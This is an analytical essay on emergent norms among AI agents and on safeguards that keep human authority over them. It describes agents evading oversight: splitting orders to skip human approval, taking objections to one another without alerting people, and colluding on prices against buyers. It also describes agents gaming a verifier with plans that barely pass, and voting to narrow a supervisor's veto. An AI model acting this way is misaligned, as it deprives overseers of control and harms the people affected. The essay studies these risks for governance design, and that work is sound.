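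In Riveret and colleagues' experiment, the agents' vote for compulsory neglect also defeated the designer's aim, but it was a mistake that would have hurt the agents themselves. The pricing experiments are closer to the case of the parcels. The agents did what their owners asked, at the expense of buyers. If an online marketplace's operator wants low prices for customers, the sellers' pricing convention works against that aim even though every seller's agent is doing its job.

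As a safeguard, an approver can compare each change with the system's purpose, but can refuse only changes that somebody submits. The pricing agents never proposed a minimum price or voted on one, so an approver would have had nothing to refuse. Explicit norms are easier to oversee in this respect, even when agents write them.

### Working rules that leave people out

Human approval takes time, and agents can learn to avoid it without intending to escape control. Suppose a company requires a person to approve any purchase over $500. An agent that needs $1,200 in parts happens to place three orders of $400, and they go through immediately. Other agents see that this is faster and do the same. Every order complies with the written rule, but the agents now have a convention of splitting large purchases, which lets them go through without a person's approval.

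Such a convention can spread quickly even if few agents start it. Suppose 10 per cent of agents split their orders and finish ten jobs a day, while the rest wait for approval and finish eight. If agents copy each method in proportion to how much it gets done, the ratio of splitters to waiters grows by a quarter each round:

1/9 × 1.25¹⁰ ≈ 1.03

After ten rounds, slightly more than half of the agents split their orders. *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach and Law, 2026) makes a similar argument with a story about fishing boats. Ninety boats turn back after a warning about whales, ten carry on, and only those ten come home with a catch. Bariach and Law conclude that even if each agent is well-aligned, meaning that it acts on human values, the group is not necessarily well-aligned.

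The story and the calculation both assume that agents who ignore the rule do better and that others copy them. An owner can change these incentives by crediting agents for time spent waiting, or by adding up related orders before applying the limit. The argument therefore shows that badly chosen incentives could lead agents to ignore the rule, but not that this is inevitable.

In at least one real case, AI agents have made working rules that no person set. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another developed coordination rules such as hold, veto and stop, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting people. None of those agents did so, but some raised their concerns with other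 agents.

METR may have missed some cases because it searched about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long, using AI agents that it says are often unreliable. The finding still matters for oversight. A rule that lets any agent veto an action can prevent accidents, and people might have chosen a similar rule for that reason. But if agents take their objections to one another, people may never hear about them. A single incident cannot show how often this happens, or whether agents would behave the same way in ordinary work.

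### How supervisors can strengthen a norm they never chose

People who supervise agents can also reinforce the agents' norms by accident. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) uses a hypothetical social welfare scenario to identify possible risks in public administration. The scenario concerns "implicit social scoring", in which interacting agents in effect rate people although nobody set out to build a rating system.

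A supervisor's habits could help such a norm take hold. Suppose one agent summarises benefit applications and notes that some applicants reply late. A second agent starts to treat late replies as a sign of unreliability and recommends refusing those applications. A caseworker has to approve 1,000 of these recommendations, half of which are wrong. The caseworker has time to read only 100 files closely, finds all 50 mistakes in them, and accepts the other 900 recommendations.

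The records show that a person approved 950 of 1,000 recommendations. If the agents learn from those records, or a manager uses them to judge the agents, the recommendations will appear 95 per cent accurate instead of 50 per cent. The agents then have more reason to treat late replies as a warning sign, and the caseworker has more reason to trust them. The office may soon have a norm that neither the caseworker nor any official chose, but that has a long record of human approval.

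The caseworker's corrections could stop this loop if the office recorded which files a person had read. The approval rate among the 100 files that had been read was 50 per cent, the true figure. Human review can therefore be good evidence about a norm, but only if people keep real judgements separate from routine acceptance.

### Do agents police one another?

Agents may also protect people from bad norms by objecting to one another's behaviour. MoltNet recorded some such objections on Moltbook. In *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, Manik and Wang (2026) analysed 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments by 14,490 agents to see how agents responded to potentially risky instructions. Most of these agents had presumably never dealt with one another before.

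Manik and Wang identified posts with instructions by searching for terms such as "run", "execute", "must" and "how to", which appeared in 7,173 posts, or 18.4 per cent. They also used keywords to sort the comments, counting those with terms such as "unsafe", "risky" or "don't do this" as warnings and those with phrases such as "good idea" as endorsements. Most comments were neither. Posts with instructions drew a higher proportion of warnings and slightly fewer endorsements than other posts, though endorsements were more common than warnings across all posts. The paper charts the warning rates without stating the percentages, so it is hard to say how much higher the rate was for posts with instructions.

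The difference is also hard to interpret. The keywords pick out instructions whether or not they are dangerous, so "you should read this poem" could count as risky. A post about running a program is more likely than a poem to attract the word "unsafe", even in a comment such as "this isn't unsafe at all". The data contain far fewer comments than posts, so at least 85 per cent of the posts have no recorded comment. Feng and colleagues counted about three comments per post on the same site, so the data probably leave out most of the replies.

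Manik and Wang acknowledge that they do not know whether any agent carried out an instruction, so they cannot tell whether a warning ever prevented harm. Owners' prompts may also have produced some of the warnings. The study is reasonable evidence that agents sometimes object to one another's advice, but not that they do so reliably.

Even reliable policing among agents would help people only if the agents enforced the right norms. The pricing agents also policed each other. When one cut its price, the other tended to cut its own in response, and this helped keep prices high for buyers.

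## How can people keep authority over norm change?

Because agents may enforce norms that harm people, someone needs the power to refuse or undo a norm. The most direct arrangement is to give a person final approval, which Morris-Martin and colleagues suggest for systems that deal directly with people or could cause a catastrophe. In one version, software recommends a change, which takes effect only if a person accepts it. A warehouse might let a program approve a new direction for an aisle that only robots use, but leave decisions about aisles that robots share with people to a supervisor.

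The person and the system may still disagree about the goals. Suppose the robots propose to stop slowing down near the packing stations. The system's written goals are fast deliveries and no collisions, and a simulation shows the change serves both. The supervisor refuses because the packers find fast robots frightening and several have threatened to quit. Morris-Martin and colleagues think such disputes might need arbitration. But if the person is supposed to have the final word, the refusal should stand while people correct the written goals. Waiting is risky mainly when the existing norm is dangerous, so the supervisor also needs the power to suspend a norm at once.

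Nobody has tested a human approver in this framework. The 2023 experiments used a program.

### Rules that agents cannot vote away

A person's veto over rule changes offers little protection if agents can vote to narrow what it covers. Suppose robots can change minor rules by majority vote but need a supervisor's consent to change safety rules. If they can also change the list of safety rules by majority vote, they can take the speed limit off the list and then raise it without the supervisor's consent.

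Two-tier rules close this loophole. Agents may amend ordinary norms, such as aisle directions, but not the rules about who votes, who approves and which norms count as ordinary. Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, calls the upper rules "entrenched". People can change them only with notice, the consent of every class of party and human sign-off.

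Agents can also have limited power to adjust ordinary norms. In Ghoroghi's example of an office building, the normal summer limit is 26 °C. The tenants' agent may raise it to 27 °C for an afternoon in return for payment, but no agent can change the entrenched ceiling of 28 °C.

A number is harder to reinterpret than a word such as "clear", but it still depends on the equipment that measures it. Ghoroghi points out that a manipulated sensor could defeat the rules without anyone changing them, so the system has to check where its readings come from.

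### How much approval does a change need?

Somebody still has to decide which norms to entrench. Ghoroghi starts from a criterion that James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock proposed in 1962 for choosing how a group should make decisions. For each kind of decision, the group should pick the approval rule with the lowest total of

expected external costs + decision costs

External costs are the harm people suffer from decisions they did not agree to. Decision costs are the time and effort needed to reach agreement.

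Suppose a harmful change costs other people $200 if it is to an aisle's direction and $100,000 if it is to the speed limit near workers. The table compares the costs per proposed change under three approval rules.

| Who must approve | Chance that a harmful change gets through | Decision cost | Total for aisle direction | Total for speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most robots | 5% | $1 | $11 | $5,001 |
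| Most robots and a supervisor | 1% | $30 | $32 | $1,030 |
| Most robots, a supervisor and the workers | 0.1% | $500 | $500 | $600 |

The robots' vote alone is cheapest for the aisle, while the speed limit justifies asking the robots, the supervisor and the workers. With these figures, the vote alone is best when a harmful change would cost less than $725. Above that, a supervisor's approval is worth adding, and above about $52,000, so is the workers' consent.

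The calculation depends on probabilities that may be unknown, so Ghoroghi replaces expected harms with the worst harms across the range of plausible estimates. A rule belongs in the entrenched tier if the worst-case harm from letting the parties who are present amend it exceeds the worst-case harm from the delay and rigidity of entrenchment. The harm from amendment often falls on people who are absent or who will use the building later.

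Suppose a speed limit applies at night, when the warehouse is nearly empty. Leaving it to the robots would cost an estimated $100 per proposed change, but could plausibly cost up to $2,000. Entrenching it would probably cost $400 in delay, and $600 at worst. Leaving it to the robots therefore has a lower expected cost but a higher worst-case cost than entrenching it.

Worst-case reasoning can also count against entrenchment, because rigid rules can be dangerous too. If a spill makes the only permitted route unsafe, a rule that takes a week to amend could do more harm than a hasty vote. The result also depends on which estimates count as plausible, so whoever decides this has a good deal of power over the result.

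### An independent check on every command

Entrenched rules also need enforcement. In Ghoroghi's design, agents can operate the building's equipment only through an independent program called the verifier. It predicts what each command would do and blocks any that would break certain rules, whatever the agents have agreed. Engineers already use similar filters to keep individual controllers within safe limits. Ghoroghi's main addition is a check that is independent of all the agents, gives reasons for each refusal and allows appeals to people.

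Ghoroghi describes one summer afternoon in the office building. At 13:20 the electricity grid's agent offers to pay for a 120-kilowatt cut in demand between 14:00 and 16:00, and needs a commitment within 60 seconds. The building operator's agent proposes to cut 150 kilowatts by cooling less, because a bigger cut earns more. The tenants' agent agrees to the 27 °C limit for the afternoon.

The verifier predicts that the top floor will reach 27.5 °C, give or take 1.2 °C. For the ordinary limit it uses the central prediction, which is half a degree too high. For the entrenched ceiling it adds the full margin of error, and the resulting 28.7 °C is also too high. Four seconds after receiving the plan, the verifier rejects it and lists both violations. The operator's agent then offers to cool the building in advance and cut only 120 kilowatts. The predicted peak falls to 26.7 °C, or 27.9 °C with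 the margin, and the verifier accepts. The whole exchange takes 47 seconds.

The temperature ceiling gets the stricter test because it protects occupants who had no part in the bargain. In the example, the margin covers 95 per cent of errors. If the errors follow a bell curve, the first plan had about a 21 per cent chance of taking the top floor above 28 °C, and the second about 1.7 per cent. Sixty plans like the second in one summer would still cause about one breach on average. Ghoroghi's figures are illustrative, and real margins are often larger.

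An operator who disagrees with a refusal can appeal to human auditors, who examine how accurate the verifier has been. Wrongful permissions are easier to find than wrongful refusals. If an approved plan overheats a room, the sensors record it and an audit begins automatically. After a refusal, nobody can measure how hot the room would have become, so the auditors have to test the plan on a more detailed model. If they corrected only wrongful permissions, the verifier would tend to become too strict.

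Agents may also learn to design plans that barely pass. Ghoroghi suggests limiting how often they can resubmit a plan and penalising agents whose results are repeatedly near the edge of the predicted range. Other open questions include who pays for the verifier's mistakes and what the verifier should do if no available command satisfies every entrenched rule. Tenants also may not have chosen the agent that bargains for them.

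Ghoroghi's proposal is an untested research agenda. It also suits some norms much better than others. A verifier can predict a temperature far more easily than it could assess whether a robot is being "considerate". Even within the building, Ghoroghi would check carbon emissions afterwards instead of blocking commands, because the forecasts are too uncertain.

### Simpler safeguards

Several cheaper devices can limit what agents do to their norms.

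| Device | What it misses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Marking which rules agents may revise | Harmful changes to the marked rules, and faults in the others | Morris-Martin and colleagues used it in 2023, but to shorten the search |
| A list of forbidden revisions | Harmful changes that nobody foresaw | It stopped proposals to delete the capacity rule in the same experiments |
| A trial run before approval | Harm that appears later or outside the simulation | In Rehm's fishery, it missed a faulty welfare law |
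| An expiry date | Harm before the norm expires | The voting experiments did not test it |
| Reversal by people | Harm that nobody notices or that is permanent | Aave's settings were quick to correct, but the forced sales stood |

A list of forbidden revisions can miss others that have the same effect. A list that bars agents from deleting a room's capacity limit might still let them raise the limit from one agent to 1,000. A better list would protect the rule's purpose, for example by barring any revision that lets the room become dangerously crowded. But then somebody has to define "dangerously crowded" and test for it.

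Expiry dates work best for norms that relax a restriction. If permission to drive faster lapses after 30 days, the robots go back to the slower speed, but people lose their protection if a speed limit lapses because nobody remembered to renew it. Renewal can also become routine, and then the expiry date adds little.

Reversal is harder when norms depend on one another. Suppose robots make aisle 7 run north and then make aisle 8 run south so that there is a way back. If a supervisor later reverses only aisle 7, both aisles run south and the robots have no return route. People therefore need to be able to restore all the norms as they stood on an earlier date, not just undo one.

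None of these devices does much about a convention, because there is no text to mark, test or repeal.

### Do human approvers really check?

A person who approves every request provides no protection, and people are more likely to do this when they are asked repeatedly. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews research on people who supervise automated systems. Users who must repeatedly approve an agent's next step develop "approval fatigue" and stop looking closely. People also tend to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, especially if they see it before forming their own view. Experienced software developers trusted a coding agent to follow its plan, and assumed that code that passed its tests was correct.

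This gets worse when harmful changes are rare. Suppose a supervisor reviews 40 norm changes a day and one in 500 is harmful, so that a harmful one comes up about once every two and a half working weeks. A supervisor who approved everything unread would still have a record of being right 99.8 per cent of the time.

Mitchell and colleagues also argue that extended use of AI erodes the skills people need to oversee it. They draw on Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, and the less ready they are when it fails. A supervisor who used to write the warehouse's traffic rules but has spent two years approving robots' drafts may no longer notice that closing aisle 7 will jam aisle 8. If developers then train the agents on careless approvals, the agents may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim.

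The evidence for inattention is stronger than the evidence for lasting loss of skill. Mitchell and colleagues ran no experiment of their own, and some of the evidence they cite is indirect. For example, one study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, a very different task from supervising agents. Other evidence is self-reported. Mitchell and colleagues reject the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine only returns results to evaluate, whereas an agent asks for permission to act. That difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt.

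Their remedies include:

- Asking reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the agent's recommendation.
- Grouping related changes, so that a reviewer sees the plans for aisles 7 and 8 together.
- Having people regularly do the underlying work without AI, which for a supervisor could mean drafting norms from the logs.
- Scheduling breaks and rotating reviewers between tasks.
- Choosing reviewers who do not benefit from approval. A manager whose bonus depends on deliveries should not decide on speed limits.

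They also suggest planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. If a supervisor catches 12 of 20 planted bad norms, the estimated detection rate is 60 per cent, although with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36 to 81 per cent. The system would have to keep the planted norms from taking effect. Such tests measure attention much better than an approval record does, but Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is also workplace surveillance. Employers could use the results to judge performance, and reviewers could learn to satisfy the measure, for instance by waiting before they click if a program flags quick approvals.

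Mitchell and colleagues took many of these remedies from earlier research and added some of their own, but they have not tested the combination. They also note early evidence that users may dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance.

Fewer requests would probably help too. Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, thinks people can stay in the loop only with a small group of agents, "perhaps fewer than ten". He is referring to keeping track of everything agents do, and approving their norms is a smaller job. In Rehm's fishery, groups of five agents made about 18 valid proposals per run and passed four or five of them, so a human final approver would have had to read only those that passed.

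Two-tier rules can reduce the load further. If 36 of the supervisor's 40 daily changes are minor enough for the robots to decide by vote, the supervisor can spend two hours of an eight-hour day on each of the other four, instead of 12 minutes.

### When agents have different owners

A supervisor can approve norms for a whole warehouse because one organisation runs it. Reid and colleagues distinguish environments run by one organisation from those that several organisations share under agreed rules, and from open environments with no central authority. The more open the environment, the less any one organisation can do alone. If five companies share a warehouse, each can switch off its own robots, but none can change the direction of aisle 7 for everyone.

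The companies can solve this by signing a contract, before any robot enters, that names a final approver and makes that person's powers hard to change. On the open internet, agents from thousands of owners may deal with one another without such a contract.

Baronchelli expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between platforms. Baronchelli prefers the example of markets, where different institutions hold different powers, to Hobbes's idea of a single sovereign who prevents disorder. If sellers' agents have settled on a high price, for example, a seller can change its own agent's instructions, the marketplace can change how it ranks offers, and a regulator can investigate the whole market, without any of them having complete control. Baronchelli's test is whether anyone harmed by the outcome can reach someone with the authority to put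 it right.

Existing markets do not fully pass that test. Legal Theory Blog's *Booth on the Algorithmic Crowd* (2026) summarises Lincoln Booth's study of how British and EU law applies to trading systems that each behave lawfully but together put the market at risk because they rely on similar models or signals. Firms must consider foreseeable effects, trading venues can respond once effects appear, and one British provision covers practices that firms can identify in advance. But the law does not clearly cover a pattern that emerges from many separately controlled systems and becomes visible only later. Agents' conventions can easily be patterns of this kind, so dividing powers can leave nobody responsible for them.

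In *Governance by Design*, Ruan (2026) tries to fill such gaps with sixteen institutions for internet-wide agent societies, based on the sociologist Talcott Parsons's theory of what every lasting society needs. They include a machine-readable constitution that would set amendment procedures and give owners the right to override their agents. Another institution would alert people to norms that emerge among agents. Programs would watch for drift from the society's core values, but changing those values would require human involvement. Ruan also proposes a compulsory delay before constitutional changes take effect and a right to leave for owners who disagree.

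Ruan used the theory as a checklist for OpenClaw, a widely used open-source agent framework, and the services around it, including Moltbook. Only 12 of the 64 functions on the checklist were present. Nine of those were technical infrastructure and three were working mechanisms, such as scanning for malicious software. No institution formally coordinated with another, and none was based on written principles. Stricter scoring gave a total of 11, and more generous scoring gave 19.

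The count covers only publicly documented mechanisms, so it could miss informal cooperation. It also measures OpenClaw against Parsons's categories. A low score does not prove that adding the missing institutions would make the agents safer or easier to oversee, and nobody has tested the full design.

Ruan warns that building only part of a governance system could be worse than building nothing. For example, if a system can expel agents but has no appeals process, their owners can't challenge a mistake. Safeguards meant to keep powerful groups from taking over have also failed elsewhere. In one case, people used fake identities to undermine a voting method designed to limit the influence of wealth.

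The hardest problem may be getting owners to accept any common authority. Ruan compares this with the 1998 founding of ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names and had the backing of the US Department of Commerce. An agent network that spans many countries has no equivalent sponsor. A private company can partly fill this role, as Meta could after it bought Moltbook in March 2026. But Meta's commercial interests may differ from those of the agents' owners, and its control of the site does not cover deals the same agents make elsewhere.
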